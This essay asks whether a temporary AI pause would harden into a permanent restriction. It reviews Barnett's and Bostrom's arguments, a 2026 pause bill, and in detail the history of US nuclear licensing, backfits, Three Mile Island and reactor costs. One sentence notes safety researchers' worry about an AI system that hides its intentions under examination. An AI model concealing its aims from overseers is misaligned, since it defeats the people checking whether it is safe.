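# Would AI pauses be lifted? Regulatory ossification and the precedent of nuclear power

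## The concern that a temporary AI pause would become permanent

An AI pause is a halt to some kind of AI development that its supporters present as temporary, whether or not they name an end date. The best-known call for one came in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months. Thousands of people signed the letter, but the blogger Scott Alexander, who reviewed the ensuing debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), thought hardly any of them wanted exactly what it asked for. The debate was mostly about a government ban on "frontier" models, for example those trained with more computing power than GPT-4, with controls on high-performance chips to enforce it.

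Researchers do not yet know how to make sure that very capable AI systems will do what people intend, and the main purpose of a pause is to give them time to find out. But some people who accept the danger fear that a pause, or the agency that ran it, would continue after the danger had come to seem remote, and that people would go without the cures and wealth that safe AI could have brought.

### Pauses and licensing regimes

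A licensing regime forbids an activity until an agency approves each case. The United States regulates new medicines this way, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed civilian reactors this way since 1975. A pause stops everyone, however careful, until a single decision or date lets everyone proceed at once. It lasts longer than intended if someone extends it or nobody gets round to ending it. A licensing regime is not expected to end, and the agency's standard determines how much gets built. If that standard rises beyond what developers can meet, the regime can become a ban that no legislature voted for.

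One American bill, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, combines a pause with licensing and adds a permanent ban. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the law would permanently outlaw any AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause "advanced" AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set up its rules and its process for reviewing models. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that in the House version, "advanced" generally means trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetical operations, and nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system during the pause. Companies would then need government authorization to develop or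 distribute these models and approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

The pause in this bill does have an exit condition, a rule stating what must happen for the restriction to end. The department would meet it by hiring its staff and writing its rules, however dangerous AI models were at the time. Congress could therefore prolong the pause by underfunding the department, without voting to extend it.

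Neither version has left committee. Sanders means to revive the bill when the new Congress convenes in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* (2026), while the Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models by executive order. Some people want something like a licence but no pause. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed on 30 November that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. In the same post, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

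### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (September 2023) is the fullest early statement of this concern. He wrote it for an online debate within the effective altruism movement, which has long taken AI risk seriously. Barnett divided past moratoria into two groups. Scientists and governments lifted some quickly: the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974, the halt to "gain of function" research in 2014, and the US Food and Drug Administration's partial halt to genetic screening in 2013. Others became law with no end in sight: the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which the Partial Test Ban Treaty codified in 1963, and many countries' moratoria on human cloning and human germline editing.

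Six examples that one author picked by hand are not enough to estimate how often moratoria last. The list also doesn't separate restrictions that last because they are still needed from those that outlive their purpose. The 1963 ban on open-air nuclear tests still serves its purpose, because fallout is as harmful now as it was then. A critic of pauses needs cases where the restriction stayed after its purpose faded.

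Barnett saw three ways an indefinite AI pause might come about. Governments could write one into law from the start, out of the kind of fear people now have of human cloning. They could begin with a temporary halt and extend it, as Germany did after 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy became part of a full phase-out. Or they could permit AI development but regulate it so strictly that nobody could do it in practice, which is how he described nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has stayed roughly flat since 1990.

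He put the chance of such an outcome at between 10% and 50%. To qualify, legal restrictions would have to delay the proliferation of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with laissez-faire, and have no fixed, predictable expiry date, though they need not last forever. By advanced AI he meant AI that can automate nearly all human intellectual labour at a running cost below $25 per hour of thinking.

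Barnett's range is for the chance of a long restriction by any of the three routes, including a law that was never meant to be temporary. It also includes restrictions that sensible people would still want in the eleventh year because the systems were still dangerous. He did not estimate the chance that a pause, once a government started one, would last too long. When a reader pressed him in the comments, he said he had argued that a brief pause *could* lead to an indefinite one and had taken "no strong position" on the question. His range is wide, and he based it on judgement rather than deriving it from his examples.

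He expected a pause to be extended by default because nobody could prove a new system safe and governments would dread the sudden jump in capabilities after lifting it. He added a political reason, that people who cared little about catastrophe might take over the cause because they feared for their jobs or just preferred things as they were.

Barnett also thought that holding AI back for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state, since training keeps getting cheaper. He thought about 10²⁴ operations might eventually be enough to train a human-level system, and that much computing cost about $1 million when he wrote. This seems to conflict with the claim that a pause would extend itself, but both can be true over different time spans. Ordinary agencies might sustain a pause for ten or thirty years, which is all his estimate requires, while a pause lasting centuries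 would take something much worse.

Barnett said he was sympathetic to compulsory liability insurance and to licences for deploying powerful AI, though he could not judge either without the details. But the route he illustrated with nuclear power, by which a temporary pause becomes permanent, involves a licensing agency. Anyone who takes this route seriously cannot treat licensing as the safe alternative to a pause.

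The most useful reply came from David Manheim, who had argued in the same debate for a moratorium and a monitoring agency modelled on the FDA. In a passage Alexander quotes, Manheim says he is mostly convinced that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but not that a policy everybody agreed was irrelevant would stay in place indefinitely. His objection depends on people reaching that agreement, which they don't in Barnett's scenario. Nora Belrose, another participant, expected the question of when to lift a pause to become a culture war that had almost nothing to do with the state of safety research. Alexander also thought a pause would have to be temporary, but he gave an example that casts doubt on this view. A century ago, he wrote, people would have said that only a hypercompetent police state could stop Californians building houses, yet California has more or less done so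 with ordinary rules.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since put the same outcome on a list of ways in which a pause can go wrong. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, whose models often favour a short pause once very capable systems exist, warns of a brief moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or that authorities keep extending without ever making it permanent. He thinks the risk depends on who does the stopping:

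- A leading company that halts in order to spend its head start on safety is in a pause that ends by itself, when a competitor catches up.
- A government moratorium can last longer. Bostrom expects it to overstay more readily if it grows out of a mass movement that stigmatises the technology than if officials adopt it on technical grounds.
- An international prohibition with tight enforcement carries a greater risk of ossifying, because no country would be left in which development went on.

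A worldwide pause best answers the objection that rivals would race ahead, but it would also be under the least outside pressure to end, which is a problem for supporters of a pause.

### Two meanings of ossification

In the debate about AI pauses, ossification means that a restriction stays in force after the reason for it has weakened. American administrative lawyers use the word more narrowly. Federal agencies make most of their rules by "notice and comment", in which they publish a draft, take public comments and then issue a final rule. Pierce (2014), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, defines rulemaking ossification as the long time and the large amount of staff and money that an agency needs to issue a rule this way.

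The legal scholar Thomas McGarity traces the term "ossification" to E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency. In his account, in the Center for Progressive Reform's *The human cost of regulatory ossification*, presidents, courts and Congress added analytical requirements to a simple rulemaking procedure during the 1980s and 1990s, and judges came to demand a technical record that could survive close scrutiny. Scholars dispute how much this slowed agencies. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) examined the volume and speed of federal rulemaking from 1950 to 1990 and concluded that the problem was neither serious nor widespread. Pierce objected to their method and choice of period, and argued that nothing in the study contradicted the thesis.

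The narrow kind of ossification can cause the broad kind, because repealing a rule normally takes the same procedure as making one. But slow procedure should also delay new restrictions, so it does not by itself explain why requirements would pile up. That would happen only if an agency could tighten requirements more quickly, such as through conditions on individual licences, but still needed a formal rule change to loosen them. The result would be a ratchet, in which requirements are easily added but rarely removed.

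### What it means for the danger to look remote

In late 2026, few people who write about AI consider the danger remote. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, starts from the observation that hardly a week passes without new evidence that AI systems might spin out of control. But the worry about ossification concerns a later time, when "the danger looks remote" could describe at least three situations.

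Researchers might show during a pause that the danger is small. For example, they might find a reliable way to inspect a model's aims, and system after system might pass. The reason for the restriction would then be gone, and keeping it would be a clear case of ossification.

Several years without a serious incident during a pause would be weak evidence that AI was safe, because the pause itself could have prevented one or the danger might not yet have appeared. Many safety researchers worry most about a system that conceals its intentions under close examination, which would look harmless until it acted. Supporters and critics of a pause could therefore reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same uneventful decade.

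The remaining possibility is that the dangerous technology turns out to be decades away. The danger would then be just as large, but it would come later. Restricting present systems would do little good for now, but the power to restrict may eventually matter a great deal, so it would be sensible to narrow or suspend the rules while keeping the means to restore them. Critics who cite a restriction that looks pointless have not shown that it has ossified until they say which of these situations they mean.

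The concern that a pause would become permanent carries more weight if transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, arrives in the 2030s or later. Suppose it is due in 2028 and governments halt development in 2027. The halt would apply to the systems people fear while the danger was vivid, and safety researchers could study systems close to transformative AI. Keeping the halt in place a few years too long would be a real loss, but it would have been aimed at a danger that was close.

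Now suppose that the important systems are due in 2040. An agency created in response to the alarm of 2026 would by then have spent well over a decade regulating lesser systems with ordinary uses and faults. Its officials and the companies that already held licences would have settled into its procedures. Whoever then had to decide whether to allow the important systems would have inherited the restriction without having lived through the argument for it.

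A fixed threshold would make matters worse. Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. At that pace, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would cost between 1/25 and 1/128 as much after fourteen years, and a rule written for a few very large projects would cover many small ones. The House bill would have the head of the new department adjust the threshold annually, but this would help only if successive heads were willing to raise it.

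Long timelines also create the opposite risk, that an early pause might be discredited rather than become permanent. Bostrom lists the possibility that a pause comes too early, and people conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. The date on which transformative AI arrives does not determine which of these happens.

### Nuclear power as the usual precedent

Nuclear power is the usual precedent because the United States nearly stopped building reactors without ever banning them. According to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), no US reactor begun after 1978 was completed until 2023. Critics also blame regulation for a very large loss. Winter and Bullock (2026) write in *Radical Optionality* that cheaper nuclear energy could have prevented air pollution that has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people.

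LawAI, the institute where Winter and Bullock work, presents their essay as a case for measures that improve safety with little harm to innovation, and the two do not conclude that governments should leave AI alone. Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the AI Impacts piece, instead takes the reactor stop as a sign that a country can halt one technology and otherwise carry on much as before. The Los Angeles Times contributor focuses on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which reactor operators founded after Three Mile Island and which had experts from each firm inspect the others. The contributor, who sits on the institute's advisory board, credits it with making plants safer and more profitable and wants AI companies to build an equivalent.

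Applying the nuclear precedent to AI therefore requires answering several questions. Did regulation stop reactor building, or would rising costs and weak demand have ended it anyway? How much did the stop increase deaths and emissions, given what utilities would otherwise have built? Why did the restrictions last so long, and did they outlast public support? To the extent that the stop has ended, what ended it? And is AI similar enough to nuclear power for the answers to apply, given that a reactor is a large building on a known site and a trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy?

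## How American reactor licensing tightened before and after Three Mile Island

Whether regulation stopped reactor building depends partly on what the government could demand of a utility and how late in a project it could do so.

### The two-step licence

In the 1970s an electric utility needed a federal construction permit to build a reactor and a federal operating licence to run it. According to *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the utility first chose a site, hired an engineering firm and took bids for the reactor. It then applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), or to the NRC from 1975, with a preliminary safety analysis, a report on the plant's environmental effects and information for an antitrust review.

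Agency staff checked all this against a standard plan and usually sent back two rounds of questions, which often led the utility to change its design. They then wrote a safety evaluation that listed any changes the utility still disputed. This could take one or two years. An independent committee of technical experts commented on the evaluation, while other staff drafted an environmental impact statement and invited public comments.

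The agency then had to hold a public hearing, even if nobody objected to the plant. The hearing board consisted of a lawyer and two technical specialists, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. Opponents could ask to join as full parties, with the right to cross-examine witnesses. The losing side could appeal to a second board within the agency, then to the commissioners, and finally to the federal courts. The Atomic Energy Act still requires a hearing for a construction permit (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026).

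The hearings frustrated both sides. Utilities thought they prolonged licensing without making plants safer. Opponents usually got their first formal say at the hearings, after the staff had made up its mind, so they had to try to overturn a decision instead of influencing it.

The permit let the utility start building while much of the design was unfinished. Some preliminary applications contained only 10 to 20 per cent of the design information. The utility finished the design during construction and then applied for the operating licence, which required a second safety analysis, staff evaluation and expert review. This time the agency held a hearing only if someone with an interest in the case asked for one and the agency agreed. Staff could let the plant run at up to 5 per cent of full power, but the commissioners had to approve anything higher.

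Hearing boards granted every operating licence utilities requested until January 1984, when one board turned down two nearly finished reactors at Byron, Illinois, which later opened. Most utilities therefore faced little risk of outright refusal. The larger risk was that the agency would ask for changes after a utility had spent heavily on the old design.

### Changing a reactor after the permit

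A backfit is a new safety requirement that the regulator imposes on a reactor already licensed or under construction. NRC rules allowed a backfit if it would give "substantial additional protection" to public health and safety or to national defence. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the NRC had never formally used this provision. NRC staff instead changed requirements through bulletins, circulars, guides and informal meetings. A utility that had spent heavily on a plant and still needed an operating licence from the NRC had little reason to refuse.

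These informal channels let staff change requirements faster than formal rulemaking did, as a ratchet requires. But staff could in principle have used the same channels to relax requirements, so informality alone does not explain why so many of the changes added work.

In the late 1970s, for example, the NRC introduced requirements for holding pipes steady in an earthquake. Instead of simple metal supports that cost a few hundred dollars each, builders had to install "snubbers", restraints with shock absorbers that cost many thousands, to much tighter tolerances. No number of restraints makes a pipe safe in every conceivable earthquake, so an engineer can always argue for one more. But pipes expand when they heat up, so restraining them adds stress in normal operation. Extra restraints also crowd the space that inspectors and repair crews need. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded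 that most backfits made plants safer, but that some made them less safe when the agency and utilities rushed them.

Strict enforcement created much more work. Designers set the width of a common type of weld as an average, knowing that it would vary along its length, but an inspector could reject a weld that was slightly too narrow at any point, so builders made all of them bigger than necessary. Until 1975, reactor builders used the same structural steel supports as ordinary building sites. Reactor supports later came to cost two to three times as much as ordinary supports of the same quality, almost entirely because of quality-control procedures.

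By 1984 a reactor designer had to follow the NRC's main reactor regulations and ten other parts of the federal code, as well as more than 150 regulatory guides and three volumes of staff positions. The NRC could also enforce any of over 5,000 voluntary industry standards. The industry had written many of these, some in a hurry, and the NRC then applied them to the letter.

### Radiation limits without a floor

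Radiation rules were open-ended too, because regulators came to assume that no dose was perfectly safe. In the 1930s experts recommended a "tolerance dose" and assumed that anything below it was generally harmless. By the early 1940s most had given up that idea, at least for genetic damage, because even small amounts of radiation seemed to harm reproductive cells. Regulators came to rely on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose. The model predicts kD extra cancers in a population that receives a total dose D, where k is a constant that scientists estimate mainly from people who received much larger doses.

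In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at an AEC-funded laboratory, used this kind of reasoning against the agency. They calculated that 17,000 more Americans would get cancer every year if everyone received the dose permitted for the population as a whole, and later raised the number to 32,000. The AEC replied that they had extrapolated from high doses, and that the entire country could not possibly receive the dose allowed at a plant's boundary. Most radiation specialists agreed with the AEC, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history of nuclear regulation. But an argument of this form is hard to end, because if risk is proportional to dose, cutting the permitted dose to a hundredth still leaves 170 of the 17,000 cancers, and someone can reasonably ask about those. Gofman and Tamplin first wanted a tenfold cut, then wanted plants to release no radioactive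 material.

The ALARA rule requires doses to be "as low as reasonably achievable", so a plant that already meets the legal limit must still reduce doses further if it reasonably can. The AEC moved in this direction in June 1971, when it proposed design objectives that would in effect lower the permitted releases from plants about a hundredfold. In 1968 most plants had released less than 3 per cent of the legal limit for liquids and less than 1 per cent for gases, so the AEC was asking for roughly what the industry had already shown it could do. If regulators treat each improvement as proof that a lower dose is achievable, the standard can keep tightening indefinitely. The only check is the word "reasonably", which works only if the regulator is prepared to say that a further reduction would cost too much.

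In June 1990, when the public limit was 500 millirem a year, the NRC announced a policy under which it could exempt radioactive material from regulation if it exposed no individual to more than 1 millirem a year and no population to more than 1,000 person-rem (the sum of everyone's doses). At Gofman and Tamplin's original rate, 1,000 person-rem would mean about one extra cancer every two years, and an anti-nuclear group accused the agency of trading lives for the industry's profits. People at public meetings called for the commissioners to resign or face criminal charges. The commission shelved the policy and tightened the public limit to 100 millirem a year. In 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to replace both the linear model and ALARA, and a year later POWER (2026) reported that the agency was still reconsidering them.

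### The AEC's two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the AEC responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and keeping it safe. This caused little trouble at first because there were few reactors. In 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money on it but attract customers. Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Many of these were between 800 and 1,100 megawatts, though nobody had run one much larger than 200. From 1965 to 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months, and utilities were complaining bitterly before most of the environmental rules existed.

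Some of the tightening that followed addressed real gaps in engineers' knowledge. Engineers had trusted the containment building, the heavy shell around a reactor, to hold in radioactive material whatever happened inside. In 1967 a task force told the AEC that molten fuel in a large reactor might breach it, so safety would depend on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested properly. In small-scale experiments in 1970 and 1971, about 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The test rig was a poor copy of a real reactor, but the AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. When this came out, critics had evidence that the agency put its industry first. The hearings on new cooling rules took 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcripts.

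The courts forced the next change. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC read it narrowly, planning to rely on other agencies' environmental assessments, to consider the subject at hearings only if one of the parties raised it, and to postpone any such review until March 1971. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. On 23 July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" made "a mockery of the Act".

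The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, decided not to appeal, although utilities with nearly finished plants protested that they faced long delays. That October he told an industry audience not to expect the agency to keep fighting the industry's political battles, because its job was to act as a referee. In 1974 Congress divided the AEC, giving development to one new agency and regulation to another, the NRC, which opened in January 1975. Nixon had asked for a new agency partly to speed up licensing after the Arab oil embargo, though critics now blame the NRC for holding back nuclear power.

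Two months after the NRC opened, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire burned for seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. It showed that a single failure could disable safety systems that engineers had counted as backups for each other. The NRC again changed its requirements for plants already under construction.

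### The collapse in orders before the accident

By then demand for new reactors had fallen. In the second half of 1974 utilities put off about half of all nuclear projects and cancelled nine reactors because their finances were worsening and they expected to sell less electricity, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. The Office of Technology Assessment found that every reactor running or under active construction in 1984 had been ordered in 1974 or earlier. Utilities ordered a few more after that, the last in 1978, but by 1984 they had dropped or stalled all of those projects. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011* counts 259 orders in all, and only 132 of those reactors had received a full-power licence by 2011.

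Reactor orders collapsed about five years before Three Mile Island, so the accident cannot have caused the initial decline, though it may well have kept utilities from ordering again. There is a separate dispute over how much regulation had already deterred utilities by 1974, compared with weak demand and high interest rates.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open in the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the core. The emergency cooling came on as designed, but the instruments did not show the operators clearly what was happening. They did not realise the reactor was losing water, so they cut the emergency cooling back to a trickle, and about half the core melted.

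Over the next few days officials worried that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode. The governor advised pregnant women and families with small children to leave, and over five days about 144,000 people left the area. The bubble turned out to be harmless because there was too little oxygen for it to burn.

The containment held, and the NRC estimates that less than 20 curies of the reactor's 66 million curies of iodine-131 escaped. It says that studies over two decades found no rise in cancer attributable to the accident. The agency has an interest in that conclusion, but the presidential commission that investigated in 1979 also expected few if any cancers. The commission thought the most serious health effect was severe, short-lived mental stress. In 1997 the epidemiologist Steve Wing reanalysed cancer rates near the plant and argued that they were consistent with a larger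 release than officially estimated. Most specialists have not accepted his argument.

The Three Mile Island accident was alarming more for how it happened than for the radiation dose. Regulators had prepared for a large pipe to break, but a stuck valve and a few mistakes destroyed the core. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, and nobody had collected the reports and passed them on.

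After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC stopped granting operating licences. It then drew up an action plan with about 180 requirements, which ranged from minor to important, and gave utilities no guidance on which to do first. It demanded better training and testing for operators, promoted the use of simulators, and stationed at least two inspectors at every site. One utility spent $26 million on backfits at one plant in 1980 alone, and expected the changes prompted by the accident to eventually cost $74 million there. One analysis cited by the Office of Technology Assessment suggests that the changes cut the chance of a large accident by up to a factor of six at some plants. But nobody had worked out the overall effect of backfits, so the agency could not tell which requirements were worth the money.

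One of the new rules gave state governments a veto that the NRC had not intended. Under pressure from Congress, the agency required every utility to have a plan for evacuating people within ten miles of its plant, and assumed that state and local officials would help to write it. New York refused to help with the plan for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which never went into commercial service. Massachusetts refused for Seabrook, just over the border in New Hampshire. In 1988 the NRC worked around these refusals by deciding that officials would do their best in a real emergency, whatever they said beforehand. It licensed Seabrook in 1990, 17 years after the utility applied to build it.

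### A short halt and a long stop

The formal halt lasted about eleven months, ending in February 1980, when the NRC again allowed new plants to load fuel and run tests. In August 1980 the agency gave a full-power licence to a reactor at North Anna in Virginia, and it licensed more than 40 others over the next nine years. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had been shut for refuelling on the day of the accident, did not restart until 1985.

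Adding up the yearly figures in the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011* separates the halt from the longer stop in new construction:

| Period | Construction permits | Full-power licences | Reactors operable at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–64 | 20 | 14 | 13 |
| 1965–69 | 50 | 9 | 17 |
| 1970–74 | 59 | 41 | 55 |
| 1975–79 | 48 | 17 | 69 |
| 1980–84 | 0 | 19 | 87 |
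| 1985–89 | 0 | 28 | 111 |
| 1990–2011 | 0 | 4 | 104 |

The number of working reactors rose by more than 40 in the decade after the accident as utilities finished reactors they had already started building. But after 1978 the NRC received no applications for construction permits for decades, so no moratorium was needed to keep new projects from starting.

The plants that were finished took longer to build and cost more. According to a study cited by the Office of Technology Assessment, reactors with construction permits from 1966 to 1971 took about 60 to 80 months to enter service, and the time rose steadily over that period. Those with permits from 1971 to 1974 averaged 120 months, so nearly all of them were still unfinished in March 1979. Coal plants took about 60 months throughout. At one site in Pennsylvania, Beaver Valley 1 took just over six years from the start of construction in 1970,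 and Beaver Valley 2, begun in 1974, took thirteen and a half, according to *United States of America*, a country profile from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The energy analyst Charles Komanoff calculated that, in 1982 dollars and without interest, a typical plant finished in 1971 cost $430 per kilowatt of capacity and one finished in 1978 cost $1,020. Costs had therefore more than doubled before the accident. For plants due between 1983 and 1987, the median was $1,725, with a range of $840 to $3,540. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992) places the larger jump after the accident, at least for the most expensive plants. In constant dollars, the costliest plant to open between 1981 and 1984 cost twice as much as the costliest from 1977 to 1980. The report lists redesign and retrofitting to meet new regulations as one contributor.

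The cleanest comparison is between two reactors at St Lucie in Florida, which the same company meant to be identical except for regulatory changes and some improvements in how it managed construction. The second, finished in 1983, cost about 50 per cent more after inflation than the first, finished in 1976. The increase for the industry as a whole was much larger.

### The backfit rule of 1985 and 1988

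The NRC recognised the problem with backfits fairly early, and in 1981 it set up a committee to review new requirements before staff sent them to utilities. In 1985 the commissioners adopted a rule requiring staff to show in a written analysis that a backfit would substantially increase protection and that the gain justified the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had criticised the regulators since the dispute over emergency cooling, challenged the rule in court. An appeals court struck it down in 1987 because it left room for the NRC to consider cost even when deciding what basic public safety required. The commissioners issued a narrower version in 1988, and the court upheld it the following year. It exempts changes from the cost test if they are necessary for "adequate protection" of the public or bring a plant into line with rules it should already meet.

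The rule's effect is hard to judge. Utilities had stopped applying for permits seven years before the first version, so its effect could not show up in the number of new plants. It gave the owners of the 109 reactors operable at the end of 1988 some protection against future demands, but it did not require the NRC to justify the requirements it had added in the 1970s or after Three Mile Island. A utility considering a new reactor would still have had to meet all of them.

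## How much of the nuclear slowdown regulation caused

To say that regulation stopped American reactor building is to claim both that safety rules made reactors much more expensive and that utilities stopped ordering them because of the expense. Either could be true without the other. Rules might have doubled the cost of reactors that utilities no longer needed, or high costs might have deterred utilities but risen for reasons that had little to do with the rules.

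The popular version also blames a single event, the Three Mile Island accident. Ted Nordhaus gives this account in *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants cheaper nuclear power. He writes that after the accident the cost of the plants then under construction "went through the roof", and that the country stopped building them as a result. But Hultman and Koomey (2013) had already pointed out that 40 per cent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. This is evidence against blaming the accident, but not against blaming regulation, which had been tightening since about 1970.

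### Why utilities cancelled their reactors

*Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (Energy Information Administration, 1983) is the fullest record of why utilities cancelled reactors. By the end of 1982 they had cancelled 100, about 45 per cent of the nuclear capacity they had ordered, after spending about $10 billion on them. Many utilities gave more than one reason.

| Reason the utilities gave | Reactors cancelled partly or wholly for this reason |
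|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | about 50 |
| Difficulty raising money | 44 (5 for this reason alone) |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 37 (none for this reason alone) |
| Other kinds of power plant had become cheaper | 18 |
| A state refused to certify the plant | 6 |

Utilities had to be careful about what they blamed for abandoning a plant, because the state commissions that set their prices would let them recover from customers only money they had spent prudently. The list of reasons includes falling demand and changing rules, which were outside a utility's control, but not bad management, which a utility could control.

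The researchers checked whether each reason could justify a cancellation. Lower demand often could not, because a new reactor could still pay for itself by replacing power from oil and gas plants. They thought regulation alone could not either, but it could delay a reactor until the utility needed a quicker alternative, or raise its cost until coal was cheaper. By 1982 the agency expected new reactors to have a clear cost advantage over coal only in New England and the South Atlantic states. So regulation may have contributed to some of the cancellations that utilities attributed to finances or cheaper alternatives.

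Utilities were also short of money for reasons unrelated to reactor safety. Investor-owned utilities raised about 30 per cent of their capital from outside in the early 1960s and more than half by about 1980. Most of their shares were trading well below book value, so selling new shares to pay for a reactor hurt existing shareholders. State commissions could have eased the problem by letting utilities raise electricity prices quickly. Price control is also a form of regulation, but a more relaxed NRC would not have changed it.

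Since 1972 utilities had cancelled only 39 plants burning coal, oil or gas, with about a fifth of the capacity of the cancelled reactors. If weak demand had been the only cause, utilities would probably have cancelled more fossil plants, though the comparison is rough without knowing how many they had ordered. Reactors were easier to give up because they took longer to build, cost more and had less predictable costs. Regulation made all three problems worse, but a reactor would have taken longer and cost more to build than a coal plant under any rules.

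Demand was still a large part of the nuclear slowdown. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, listed the sharp slowdown in demand growth since 1974 first among five causes, followed by financing and then slow, uncoordinated regulation. In 1972 the AEC forecast 825 to 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, and a large reactor produces about one gigawatt. The country never had more than about 110 reactors running. Regulation can have caused hardly any of that gap, because most of the forecast reactors would have had no customers.

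### What made reactors more expensive

The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) covers 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. In 1982 dollars, including interest, those begun in 1966–67 cost about $700 per kilowatt and those begun in 1974–75 about $3,100. About $1,800 of the $2,400 increase came from the "overnight" cost, which is what a plant would cost if it could be built instantly, with no interest. The report prices everything at 1982 rates, so this part of the increase means that builders were using more labour, materials and equipment. The other $600 came from interest and from wages and prices that rose faster than inflation during construction.

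High interest rates explain less of the rise in nuclear plant costs than one might expect. In five of the years between 1971 and 1981, inflation was higher than the interest rate, so real interest rates were negative. Real rates were high after 1981, which raised the cost of plants that utilities had begun in the mid-1970s and not yet finished. Utilities still needed cash to pay interest throughout, and most of the rise in the costs they reported, before adjusting for inflation, came from interest and other time-related costs.

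The analysts had no direct measure of regulation. Earlier researchers had used the number of regulations or the total size of the nuclear industry as a proxy. But a bigger industry is also more experienced, which should lower costs, so an estimate based on size mixes the two effects. The length of construction predicted costs well, but the analysts thought it only reflected design changes, safety retrofits and falling labour productivity. Utilities that managed their own construction projects had clearly lower costs, and their costs fell as they gained experience.

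Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, studied costs by breaking a plant into its parts. They began with 107 American reactors and calculated a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time the industry doubles its total capacity. The rate is positive for most technologies, but for American reactors it was minus 115 per cent, so the cost more than doubled with each doubling of capacity. Costs also rose for each of the four most common standard designs when they were examined separately, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

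Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 per cent of the increase in the cost of one type of Westinghouse plant between 1976 and 1987, according to an analysis of a government database that lists 61 separate costs. The people who compiled the database blamed new rules, constant redesign, rework, inflexible quality checks, managers preoccupied with inspections, and the low morale that resulted. They did not say how much each contributed, so nobody has worked out how much of this largest part of the increase came from regulation.

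The team did attempt that division for one component, the containment building. They modelled its direct cost per watt as the sum, over steel, reinforcing bar and concrete, of

(V / Q) × (f × p + w / v)

where V is the volume of the structure, Q the plant's output, f the fraction of the volume that the material fills, p its price, w the hourly wage and v the volume that a worker installs in an hour. If v halves, the labour cost doubles even though the design is the same. This is roughly what happened between 1976 and 1987, when output per hour fell by 40 per cent for steel and 50 per cent for concrete. Productivity in construction as a whole fell much more slowly. Most of the increase came after 1987, when Westinghouse brought in a new design, the AP1000. Its steel shell stands apart from the concrete so that air can cool it without pumps, and it had to be five times as thick.

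They then assigned each change to a likely cause. They attributed about 30 per cent of the increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety inspectors and quality checks interrupting work on site, and another 30 per cent to research and redesign. They called the remaining 40 per cent or so "worsening despite doing", in which workers became less productive for reasons such as bad morale or missing tools. In a 1980 survey, craft workers said they lost about 11 hours a week to missing materials and tools, 8 to crowding and clashes with other crews, and nearly 6 to redoing work. Utilities could have supplied the tools without the NRC's permission, but some of the rework followed changes in the rules.

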